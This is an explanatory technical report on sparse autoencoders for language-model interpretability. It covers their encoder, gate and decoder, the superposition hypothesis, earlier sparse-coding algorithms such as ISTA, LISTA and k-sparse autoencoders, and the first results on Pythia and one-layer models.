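# The structure of a sparse autoencoder: encoder, gate, sparse code and decoder directions

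## The parts of a sparse autoencoder and what each one does

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of another neural network, usually a language model. It takes a vector from inside that model, turns it into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from the list. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts do. Researchers find it appealing because many entries in the list track something a person can name, such as an apostrophe or a stretch of Arabic script.

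### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token in a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces an activation vector x, which is a list of d numbers, where d depends on the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly with vectors of 512 and 1,024 numbers from two small Pythia models. They took most of these vectors from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Researchers also train autoencoders on the separate outputs of a layer's attention block, which moves information between tokens, and its MLP block, a small feed-forward network that processes each token on its own.

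Such a vector is often hard to interpret one number at a time. Inside an MLP block, each number is the output of one neuron. Some neurons respond to a single recognisable thing, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they can learn very little from a high value on one of them.

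Sparse autoencoders use directions in the space of activation vectors as their basic unit. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a feature is a property that the model represents as one of these directions. The stronger the property, the further the activation vector extends in that direction. If two features have strengths f₁ and f₂ and directions w₁ and w₂, the activation vector is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". The model may compute the strengths non-linearly, but the activation vector has to be a sum of the directions weighted by those strengths.

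This is an assumption that does not hold everywhere. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on both sides and treats it as a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a possible exception, in which some models arrange the days of the week and the months in a circle, which needs two dimensions. That interpretation is open to dispute, since several one-dimensional features squeezed into a layer could also produce a circle.

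A space of d dimensions can have at most d directions at right angles to one another, so a model that represents more than d features must let some of their directions overlap. According to the superposition hypothesis, language models do this. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the features whose directions overlap with its direction look slightly active too.

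Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition in tiny networks. They trained the networks to compress a list of artificial features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct the list. With five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were active. When they were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, the network stored extra features on overlapping directions. When the five features were equally important and each was active on 5 per cent of inputs, their directions formed a regular pentagon.

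Shi and colleagues show why rarity matters with a case in which two features share a single dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the model stores only their difference, f₁ − f₂, so a positive number means the first feature is on and a negative number means the second is. ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, recovers the first feature when applied to the stored number and the second when applied to its negative. This fails only when both features are on and cancel out, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.05 the method recovers about 95 per cent of each feature's variance, while the best linear method recovers half, however rare the features are. Reading features out of superposition therefore takes a non-linear step, which a sparse autoencoder includes.

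As Barez and colleagues stress, no one has proven that large language models store features this way. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it, because they can arise even when feature directions don't overlap. For example, if two perpendicular feature directions are each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features.

If the hypothesis is right, older tools such as principal component analysis, which return at most d directions, cannot give each feature its own. The autoencoder therefore needs more directions than the activation vector has dimensions. But d numbers cannot in general determine a longer list of unknowns, so infinitely many combinations of directions add up to the same vector. Bricken and colleagues explain that finding the right combination is feasible only because it is sparse, with all but a few of its entries at zero.

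### The forward pass

The hidden layer of a sparse autoencoder consists of m units. Many papers call these units features, but *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public release of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses the word "latents", to keep what the autoencoder has learned apart from the features that the studied model is supposed to contain. The list of all m latent values for one input is the code, z. The full computation takes two lines:

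z = gate(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The input x and its reconstruction x̂ have d entries each, and the code z has m. The encoder matrix W_enc has m rows and d columns, while the decoder matrix W_dec has d rows and m columns. The biases, b_enc with m entries and b_dec with d, are fixed offsets learned during training along with the matrices. In the autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, d was 512 and m was 4,096, so each matrix held about 2.1 million weights.

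The computation starts by subtracting b_dec from the activation vector x. Activation vectors need not be centred on zero, and b_dec stands for a typical one, so the code only has to represent how a particular vector differs from it. Bricken and colleagues initialised b_dec to the geometric median of their data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. On toy problems with a built-in offset, their autoencoder failed to behave as expected until they both subtracted b_dec at the input and added it back at the output. *Gemma Scope* nevertheless leaves out the subtraction, as does *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes autoencoders trained on the Qwen3 models. Both versions can compute the same functions, because W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc equals W_enc x plus a constant, which b_enc can absorb.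 The choice can therefore affect only how training goes.

Each row of the encoder matrix is the encoder direction of one latent. The dot product of that row and the centred vector is large when the vector extends far along that direction and negative when it points the other way. Adding the latent's entry of b_enc to the dot product gives the latent's pre-activation.

The gate then determines which latents are on. In the simplest design it is ReLU, and the encoder bias acts as a threshold. A latent with a bias of −0.3 stays at zero until its dot product exceeds 0.3, which keeps small interference from switching it on. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks used negative biases to the same effect. The bias also lowers the latent's value by 0.3 whenever it is on. Later designs replace ReLU with gates that avoid this reduction or that control the number of active latents directly.

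The decoder has no gate. It adds up one direction per latent, each scaled by the latent's value:

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d with a subscript is a decoder direction, and together these directions form the dictionary. Most values in the code are zero, so only a few terms of the sum remain. In a made-up example from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), the remaining terms for the word "me" in "Sally threw the ball to me" might be directions for personal pronouns, indirect objects and playing sports.

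Designers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, so z₁ = 3 means that the first latent adds a vector of length 3. Without that rule, the size of a latent's value would mean little, since doubling a direction and halving its value leaves the sum unchanged. Early autoencoders learned sparse codes under an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the latent values. Without the rule, training could have reduced this penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the values, without setting any latent to zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) starts from the goal of writing an activation as a sparse, non-negative combination of unit directions, and points out that this formula already has the form of an autoencoder.

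The standard decoder only adds the latents' contributions together, so each latent contributes the same vector per unit of its value, whatever else is active. *PolySAE* (2026) argues that this is too restrictive because some combinations mean more than their parts. For example, "coffee" and "star" together may call for the direction of "Starbucks", which need not be close to the sum of the two. Its proposed decoder adds terms for such pairings, while the standard decoder has to use a separate latent for them or accept the error. The advantage of plain addition is that a researcher can examine one latent's contribution without knowing the values of the others.

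### Measuring the code and the reconstruction

L0 is the number of non-zero entries in a code, and researchers usually report its average over many inputs. He and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents on the smallest of their three Qwen3 models, with a target L0 of 80 or 160. At those settings, at most about 1 per cent of the latents are non-zero on a typical token. The word "sparse" refers only to this code, and the activation vector can have a non-zero number in every position.

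An autoencoder is overcomplete when m is larger than d. The ratio m/d is called the expansion factor. Bricken and colleagues tried values from 1 to 256, which gave between 512 and 131,072 latents for their 512-number vectors. Researchers pick m before training, so it is not an estimate of how many features the studied model has. Shi and colleagues note that the true number is unknown.

The reconstruction error is the difference x − x̂, usually summarized as its squared length averaged over inputs. Because this value depends on the scale of the activations, He and colleagues also report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an autoencoder that does no better than always returning the average vector.

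Neither sparsity nor accuracy is a useful measure alone. An autoencoder whose code is always zero has an ideal L0 but returns b_dec for every input. One with 2d latents can reconstruct every vector exactly by giving each number in x one latent for its positive values and another for its negative values, but this only copies the neurons. Training therefore has to balance error against sparsity, and researchers usually compare autoencoders on the tradeoff between the two.

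### Why some texts have rows where others have columns

Papers differ in whether they write a decoder direction as a column or a row of W_dec, but the difference is only one of notation. This report, *Gemma Scope*, and the work of Bricken and colleagues treat a code as a column vector and place it to the right of the matrix, so the product is a weighted sum of columns, and each column is a decoder direction. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) and *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) use a row vector to the left of the matrix, which makes the decoder directions rows. Each matrix in one convention is the transpose of its counterpart in the other.

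| | Codes as column vectors | Codes as row vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder step | x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec | x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec |
| Shape of W_dec | d × m | m × d |
| Decoder direction of latent i | column i of W_dec | row i of W_dec |
| Shape of W_enc | m × d | d × m |
| Encoder direction of latent i | row i of W_enc | column i of W_enc |

Cunningham and colleagues write codes as column vectors but call the rows of their matrix the dictionary. Their autoencoder uses a single matrix, M, as the encoder and its transpose as the decoder, so each row of M is both the encoder direction and the decoder direction of one latent.

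### Three directions in a plane

An autoencoder small enough to work out by hand has d = 2 and m = 3. Its decoder directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

In this example, the encoder uses the same three directions, both biases are zero, and the gate is ReLU. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the others. Shi and colleagues analyse this arrangement, and Elhage and colleagues argue that it is the best way to fit three equally important, equally rare features into two dimensions.

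For the input 2d₁, which is the vector (2, 0), the pre-activations are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the code is (2, 0, 0) and the decoder returns 2d₁ exactly. The overlap between directions causes only negative interference here, which the gate removes. The same happens for any single active direction at any strength, so three features fit into two dimensions without loss when only one is active at a time.

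If the input is d₁ + d₂, which is the vector (1/2, √3/2), the first latent's pre-activation is 1/2, the sum of 1 from its own direction and −1/2 from the overlap with d₂. By symmetry, the second latent also gets 1/2, and the third gets −1. The code is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder returns a vector that points in the same direction as the input but has half its length.

The encoder activates the right latents but gives them the wrong values. The decoder would rebuild the input perfectly from the code (1, 1, 0), but this encoder does not produce that code. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the reconstruction of this input, but the autoencoder would then reconstruct the earlier input, 2d₁, as 4d₁.

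The example also shows why a code has to be sparse to identify the active features. The three directions add up to zero, so (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (3, 3, 2) all produce the same vector, and only the preference for few active latents singles out (1, 1, 0). But if all three features are active at equal strength, they cancel and the activation vector is (0, 0), so no method can distinguish that input from one in which no feature is active.

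A two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem of overlap between directions. Shi and colleagues cite the Welch bound, a classical lower limit of √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) on the largest overlap among n unit directions in d dimensions. For three directions in a plane it gives 1/2, so no arrangement improves on the triangle. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions it gives about 0.04. Particular pairs in a trained dictionary can overlap much more than this minimum, and small overlaps can also add up when 80 or 160 latents are on at once.

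### What a researcher takes away

Researchers already have the activation x, so they use the reconstruction mainly to check that the code accounts for it. They keep the codes, which show when each latent is on and how strongly, and the decoder directions, which show what each latent adds to the activation when it is on.

Cunningham and colleagues examined both the inputs that activate one latent and the effect of removing it. Across a body of text, the latent activated mostly on apostrophes, and its weaker activations included some other punctuation. Other latents responded to the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't". Subtracting the latent's contribution from the model's activations most weakened the prediction of the token "s", which usually follows an apostrophe in a possessive or in "let's". Before Bricken and colleagues count a decomposition as useful, they ask that a description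 of the inputs that activate a latent fit the effect of the latent's direction on the rest of the model.

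## Sparse coding before language models, 1996 to 2013

The decoder in a sparse autoencoder comes from sparse coding, a method from the 1990s that also represents each input as a sum of a few learned directions. Early sparse coding found the code for each input by iterative search rather than with a trained encoder. Researchers later trained encoders as a faster substitute.

### Learning directions from photographs

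Simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex of mammals, respond to edges and bars at a particular position, orientation and scale. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether a preference for sparse codes was enough to produce such responses. They wrote an image patch x approximately as Wz, where the columns of W are the directions and z is the code. Leaving out a scaling constant, they looked for the W and z that minimise

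‖x − Wz‖² + λ Σ S(zᵢ)

Here ‖x − Wz‖² is the squared reconstruction error, S is a penalty on each entry of the code, and λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. They tried |z|, log(1 + z²) and −exp(−z²) as S and got similar results. Using |z| gives the L1 penalty, which early sparse autoencoders also used. It favours codes that concentrate their activity in a few entries. For example, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have almost the same length, but their L1 penalties are 1 and about 1.4.

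Olshausen and Field filtered ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest and cut them into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. They started 192 directions at random values and trained them on about 400,000 patches. After training, most of the directions were striped patterns, each confined to one part of the patch, with its own orientation and scale. On average they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for real simple cells, so the match was reasonable but not exact. Principal component analysis, which looks for perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gave patterns that spread over the whole patch, and most of them did not match any known cell.

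A patch has 256 pixels, so 192 directions were not overcomplete when compared with the number of pixels. Olshausen and Field (1997) examined the overcomplete case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. When directions overlap, a sparse code uses only those needed to reconstruct a given image. The code is therefore a nonlinear function of the image, although the reconstruction is a linear function of the code.

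### Two problems in alternation

Neither the codes nor the dictionary are known at the start, and searching for both at once is hard because the objective is not convex, which means that a search can settle on a solution that is not the best one. Sparse coding therefore alternates between two easier problems. It holds the dictionary fixed and finds the best code for each input, then holds the codes fixed and improves the dictionary. With a small step size η, the dictionary update for one input is

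W ← W + η(x − Wz)zᵀ

Each direction moves towards the part of the input missing from the reconstruction, in proportion to its entry in the code, so directions with zero entries do not move.

An L1 penalty needs a rule that stops the directions from growing. In *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition* (2008), Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun therefore rescaled every direction to length 1 after each update. Olshausen and Field had instead adjusted the lengths so that every entry of the code kept the same variance. A penalty that counted the non-zero entries would not need such a rule, because rescaling does not change the count.

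K-SVD, an algorithm from 2005, updates the dictionary one direction at a time. It gathers the inputs whose codes use that direction and subtracts the contributions of all the other directions. It then uses a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, to find the single direction and set of values that best fit the remainder. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) considered this too much computation for large problems because every direction needs its own decomposition.

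### Finding a code step by step

The ideal code would reproduce the input with the fewest non-zero entries, but finding it means searching through combinations of directions, and the number of combinations grows rapidly with the size of the dictionary. For a fixed dictionary, replacing the count of non-zero entries with the L1 penalty makes the problem convex. The task is then to minimise ½‖x − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the code.

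The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, does this by repeating one line, usually starting from a code of zeros:

z ← h(z + (1/L)Wᵀ(x − Wz))

The algorithm first computes the error x − Wz that the current code leaves. It then takes the dot product of this error with every direction and adds 1/L of the result to the code. This gradient step reduces the squared error. L must be larger than the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW so that the steps do not overshoot when directions overlap. The function h, called soft thresholding, then moves every entry towards zero by λ/L and sets entries smaller in magnitude than that to exactly zero. Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2004), in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*, proved that such a procedure converges.

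Repeating the encoding step improves the code for the three directions in a plane from the previous section. For the input d₁ + d₂, the one-pass encoder returned (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). With L = 2, λ = 0.1 and only non-negative codes allowed, h subtracts 0.05 and replaces negative results with zero. The first step gives (0.2, 0.2, 0), the second (0.35, 0.35, 0) and the third about (0.46, 0.46, 0). After ten steps the two active entries are at about 0.76, and they converge to 0.8. Each step corrects for the overlap between directions by comparing the input with the current code's reconstruction. The entries stay 0.2 too low because raising them above 0.8 would increase the L1 penalty by more than it would reduce the reconstruction error. This underestimation is called shrinkage.

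The first step of ISTA is a sparse autoencoder's encoder. Starting from a code of zero, it computes ReLU((1/L)Wᵀx − λ/L), which has an encoder matrix (1/L)Wᵀ, a bias of −λ/L on every latent and a ReLU gate. Unlike the encoder, ISTA then compares the code's reconstruction with the input and adjusts the code.

ISTA converges slowly. Beck and Teboulle (2009) introduced a faster version, FISTA, in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*. FISTA adds momentum by starting each step a little beyond the latest code, in the direction of the last change. After t steps, the upper bound on the gap between the objective value and its minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/t², compared with 1/t for ISTA. Gregor and LeCun (2010) reported in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* that FISTA could still need several dozen iterations for an accurate code.

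Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang introduced in 1993, builds a sparse code one direction at a time, without an L1 penalty. It picks the direction with the largest dot product with the input, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on what is left until it has picked k directions. A common variant, orthogonal matching pursuit, refits the values of all chosen directions after every pick. Both methods are greedy, so an early wrong choice stays in the code.

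### When only one sparse code fits

A solver can return a sparse code that reproduces the input perfectly but has the wrong entries active, if another sparse code also reproduces it. Suppose two different codes z and z′ each have at most k non-zero entries and produce the same vector. Then W(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries. Every k-sparse code is therefore unique exactly when every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, which requires at least 2k dimensions.

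In the plane, any two of the three directions are independent but all three together are not, so the condition holds only for k = 1. Classical sparse coding allows negative values in codes, so (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same vector. Requiring non-negative values rules out the second code, so this restriction can make a code unique where the general condition fails.

Checking every set of 2k directions in a large dictionary is impossible in practice. A simpler test uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute dot product between two different unit directions. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that a code with fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) non-zero entries is the sparsest possible code for its vector. Makhzani and Frey quote this bound without the factor ½, but the triangle shows that the factor is needed. With μ = 1/2, their version would allow three active directions instead of one. For 4,096 directions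 in 512 dimensions, μ is at least 0.04 by the Welch bound, so even with the best possible dictionary, the guarantee covers only codes with up to 12 non-zero entries.

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, offers guarantees for denser codes. Its central condition, the restricted isometry property, requires the dictionary to nearly preserve the length of every sparse code. In symbols, there must be a small number δ such that

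(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s non-zero entries. To tell k-sparse codes apart, the condition must hold for s = 2k, because the difference between two such codes can have that many non-zero entries. Any δ below 1 then makes the codes unique, since no non-zero difference can map to zero. Candès showed in 2008 that if δ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, minimising the L1 norm among all codes that reproduce the input exactly finds the correct one.

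Dictionaries of random directions satisfy this condition with high probability once the number of dimensions d is at least a constant times k·log(N/k), where N is the number of directions, written m elsewhere in this report. The logarithm reflects the number of ways to choose k active entries out of N. For k = 80 and N = 16,000, k·log(N/k) is about 424 with the natural logarithm. Quadrupling the dictionary to 64,000 directions raises it only to about 535. A space can therefore hold far more features than it has dimensions, provided few are active at once. These figures omit the constant and are not estimates of how many dimensions a language model needs.

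Trained dictionaries are not random, and a single pair of similar directions can break the condition. If two unit directions have a dot product of 0.9, the code (1, −1) has a squared length of 2, but the vector it produces has a squared length of 0.2, so δ must be at least 0.9. Codes that use one of these directions are hard to distinguish from codes that use the other, especially when the input is noisy.

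### Recovering the dictionary is a separate problem

All these guarantees assume that the dictionary is known and correct. A researcher who has only the inputs must also find the directions, and if the dictionary is wrong, even a unique code is little evidence of how the inputs arose. Even if the researcher finds the correct directions, their order is arbitrary, and so are their signs if codes can be negative.

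The data must also vary enough to separate the directions. If two perpendicular features always occur together at equal strength, a dictionary can represent both with one unit direction halfway between them. When each feature has strength 1, the single direction has a value of √2, while the two separate directions have values that add up to 2. Both options reconstruct the data perfectly, but the L1 penalty is lower for the merged direction.

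Olshausen and Field tested dictionary recovery on artificial images built from known parts. The parts were single pixels, striped gratings, or overlapping striped patches known as Gabor functions, with one kind used in each test. Starting from random directions, their algorithm found the parts in all three tests. This is direct evidence that sparse coding can recover a dictionary, at least when the data really are sparse sums. For the natural photographs, the true parts are unknown, so the resemblance to simple cells is only indirect evidence.

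### Training a network to predict the code

Computer vision researchers wanted to use sparse codes to recognise objects, but a solver had to run anew on every patch of every image. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained an encoder to predict the result in one pass. Their method, Predictive Sparse Decomposition, adds a third term to the objective:

‖x − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ + α‖z − F(x)‖²

The encoder F is a linear map followed by tanh and a learned scale for each entry. The new term pulls the code towards the encoder's prediction during training, so the dictionary adapts to codes that the encoder can predict. With α = 0, the objective is ordinary sparse coding. In the limit of infinite α, z must equal F(x), and the model becomes an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues reported that this limit worked well when the code was about as long as the input, but that a finite α gave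 better features for highly overcomplete codes. They did not publish figures for this comparison.

Their encoder was more than 100 times faster than an exact solver, and its codes led to slightly better object recognition. On handwritten digits, it gave the worst reconstruction of the four methods they compared but the best recognition.

Gregor and LeCun identified a weakness in such one-step encoders. If two directions represent edges at nearly the same angle, an edge that closely matches one also has a large dot product with the other, so the encoder turns on both. A solver would keep the better match and suppress the other, since the first already accounts for the edge. This suppression, called explaining away, requires the entries of the code to affect one another.

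ISTA contains that interaction. Its update can be rearranged as

z ← h(W_e x + Sz), with W_e = (1/L)Wᵀ and S = I − (1/L)WᵀW

where I is the identity matrix. Away from the diagonal, the entries of S are the overlaps between directions with their signs reversed, so an active entry lowers the input to other entries whose directions point a similar way. Gregor and LeCun kept this structure but fixed the number of iterations and trained W_e, S and the thresholds by backpropagation. They called the result Learned ISTA, or LISTA. As training targets they used optimal codes from a conventional solver, so the method needed a finished dictionary.

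They tested it on 10 × 10 pixel image patches with dictionaries of 100 and 400 directions. The table gives the squared error between the predicted and the optimal codes.

| Directions in the dictionary | FISTA, 1 iteration | One-step encoder with learned thresholds | LISTA, 1 iteration | LISTA, 3 iterations | LISTA, 7 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 3.29 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
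| 400 | 22 | 4.82 | 2.45 | 2.12 | 1.62 |

Adding one round of interaction to the one-step encoder cut its error roughly in half. FISTA needed 18 iterations to reach the same error with 100 directions and 35 with 400. LISTA can be this much faster because it only has to work on inputs like its training data, whereas FISTA works for any input. But unlike FISTA, LISTA isn't guaranteed to reach the optimal code if it runs for longer.

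Better codes also improved recognition, though by less. In a test on handwritten digits with a related learned solver, a classifier misclassified 2.65 per cent of digits using one-step codes, 2.32 per cent using codes after ten corrections, and 2.15 per cent using the optimal codes. A later section covers what a one-step encoder can and cannot recover.

### Keeping the k largest entries

Makhzani and Frey returned to computing the code in a single step but trained the encoder and the dictionary together. Their k-sparse autoencoder computes Wᵀx + b, keeps the k largest entries, sets the rest to zero, and reconstructs the input with the same matrix W. Training minimises only the squared reconstruction error. Because the gate fixes the number of active entries, the method needs no L1 penalty and avoids the shrinkage it causes. Some earlier autoencoders penalised units for being active too often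 across the whole dataset, which did not ensure a sparse code for each input.

Makhzani and Frey derived their design from a solver that alternates between guessing which entries are active and computing the best values for them. The autoencoder makes the guess once, and training replaces the exact computation of the values. They proved that the guess is correct if

kμ ≤ z_min/(2z_max)

where z_min and z_max are the smallest and largest non-zero values in a non-negative code. The condition is strict. With a coherence of 0.04 and equal values, it covers up to 12 active entries, but if the smallest value is a tenth of the largest, it covers only one. The theorem concerns which entries are active, not their values.

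They also argued that a trained dictionary must have low coherence, because the one-step guess succeeds once the reconstruction error approaches zero. This does not follow, because low coherence is sufficient for a correct guess but not necessary. The triangle's encoder, for example, picks the right two entries for d₁ + d₂ although kμ is 1, twice the limit. The guess can also be wrong even when the reconstruction is good, since different codes can produce the same vector.

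In the experiments, the choice of k affected both the learned patterns and the classification errors. On handwritten digits, an autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units learned short pieces of strokes at k = 100 and longer strokes at k = 40. At k = 10, the patterns were too large to divide the digits into parts. A simple classifier had an error rate of 1.54 per cent with k = 40, 1.35 per cent with k = 25 and 2.10 per cent with k = 10, compared with 1.60 per cent for the best competing method without further training. For classification, Makhzani and Frey kept more entries than in training. The best result used 75, although the autoencoder had learned to reconstruct from 25.

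With a small k, the gate also tended to select the same few hidden units for whole groups of inputs early in training. These units grew stronger, while units outside the top k received no gradient and stopped learning. The problem returned when researchers applied this gate to language models, and later work calls the units that stop learning dead latents. To reach k = 15, Makhzani and Frey started at k = 100, lowered k steadily over the first half of training and held it at 15 for the rest. This gave every unit a chance to learn before the selection became strict.

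## The first sparse autoencoders on language models, 2022 to 2023

The superposition hypothesis gave interpretability researchers a reason to return to sparse coding, since an overcomplete dictionary might recover a language model's features. In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture tested a simple way to learn such a dictionary in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They jointly trained a linear decoder and a one-step encoder with a ReLU gate, using an L1 penalty to keep the codes sparse. Two groups adopted the design and published results on language models in September and October 2023.

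### A test with known features

An autoencoder might reconstruct its inputs well using the wrong directions, so Sharkey and colleagues began with artificial data in which they knew the right ones. They drew 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions and built each activation vector from about five of them, with strengths between 0 and 1. After training, for each true direction, they found the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after both are scaled to length 1. If the autoencoder recovered every true direction perfectly, the average of these highest similarities would be 1.

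The autoencoder found nearly all the true directions when the L1 penalty had the right weight, even with up to eight times as many latents as features. For a dictionary of 512 latents, weights from roughly 0.03 to 0.3 worked. With a weaker penalty, the reconstruction could be accurate even though the decoder directions were wrong, so low reconstruction error alone did not show that the method had worked.

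To make the data more realistic, Sharkey and colleagues made some features more common than others and built in correlations between them. They did not vary the strength of these correlations, so the experiment does not show how well the method separates features that nearly always occur together.

Sharkey and colleagues had less success with the MLP activations of a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. They did not know the model's true features, so they looked for indirect signs of recovery, such as agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. All large enough dictionaries had found the same directions on the artificial data, but on the language model, dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions. Sharkey later wrote that he strongly suspected the dictionaries were undertrained. He also regretted dividing the L1 penalty by the number of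 latents, which weakened it in larger dictionaries and made good settings harder to find.

### The training loss

Apart from scaling constants, all three groups trained their autoencoders to minimise the same quantity, averaged over many activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

This is the sparse coding objective with an L1 penalty, but the encoder computes the code in one step, and training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together. ReLU never returns a negative number, so ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the latent values.

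Activating a latent lowers this loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty. Suppose the other latents leave an error of size a along one latent's decoder direction, which has length 1. If the latent takes the value z, the remaining squared error along that direction is (a − z)² and the latent's penalty is λz. Their sum is smallest when z is a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 1, the best value of z is 0 for an error of 0.4 and 1.5 for an error of 2. The penalty therefore makes codes sparse by removing small contributions, but it also shrinks the large ones.

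### Why the decoder directions need a fixed length

As in earlier sparse coding, training can lower the L1 penalty without making the code sparser, by lengthening the decoder directions and shrinking the latent values. Suppose training multiplies one decoder direction by 10 and divides that latent's encoder weights and encoder bias by 10. The latent is still on for the same inputs and adds the same vector to the reconstruction, but its penalty falls by 90 per cent.

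All three groups closed the loophole by holding every decoder direction at length 1. Bricken and colleagues at first let each training step change the directions freely, then reset their lengths. This interfered with the Adam optimiser, which bases its steps on running averages of past gradients, because those averages included changes in length that the reset undid. They then removed the part of each gradient parallel to the decoder direction before taking the step, which reduced the loss by a small but real amount.

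Anthropic, the AI company where Bricken and colleagues worked, later dropped the constraint. The training method in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2024 lets the directions take any length and multiplies each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder direction:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The product zᵢ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of the vector that latent i adds to the reconstruction. Multiplying a direction by 10 and dividing the value by 10 leaves this product unchanged, so such rescaling no longer lowers the sparsity penalty. After training, Anthropic divides each decoder direction by its length and multiplies the latent's encoder weights and bias by the same number. This keeps the reconstructions identical and gives every decoder direction unit length, so the latent values are comparable with those of the earlier design.

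The researchers believed this was the most important of several changes to their training method, but they had not tested every change separately. The table shows how λ affected their autoencoders with 131,072 latents, trained on MLP activations from one-layer models. Loss recovered is the share of the studied model's performance that remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

| λ | Average L0 | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
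|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |

Raising λ from 2 to 10 cut the number of active latents to a fifth and roughly quadrupled the error. The loss can't be used to choose the best setting, because changing λ changes the loss. Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty on their own autoencoders and found a smooth tradeoff, with no bend to mark a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts, though they thought confirming this would take many more experiments.

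### Results on the Pythia models

In a project that Sharkey supervised, Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders on 5 to 50 million activation vectors from the Pythia models. Each run took less than an hour on one GPU. They then needed a way to judge thousands of latents without reading examples for each one.

Latents were scored automatically. GPT-4 received five pieces of text that strongly activated a latent and wrote a description of what activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's values on ten other pieces of text, five strongly activating and five random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

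On average, the residual stream latents scored higher than single dimensions of the activation vector, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis. In the early layers, they also scored higher than directions found by independent component analysis, an older method that looks for directions with strongly non-Gaussian values. The advantage over independent component analysis had disappeared by layer 4, and in the last layer the latents scored hardly better than any of the alternatives. Latents in later layers may be harder to describe from the input alone, since many are best explained by their effect on the output, which the scoring method ignored.

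The scores also varied widely within a dictionary. Among the first five latents in one layer, the highest score was 0.57. The description "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning that description did not help predict the latent.

The reconstructions also lost information that the model used. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of the smaller model with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, rose considerably, from 25 to 40.

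### A one-layer model and a deliberately simple encoder

Bricken and colleagues chose an even simpler language model, with one attention block and one MLP block of 512 neurons. A small model probably has fewer features to find, and autoencoders for it take little compute to train. The path from its MLP activations to its output scores is also almost linear, which makes the effect of each decoder direction easy to calculate.

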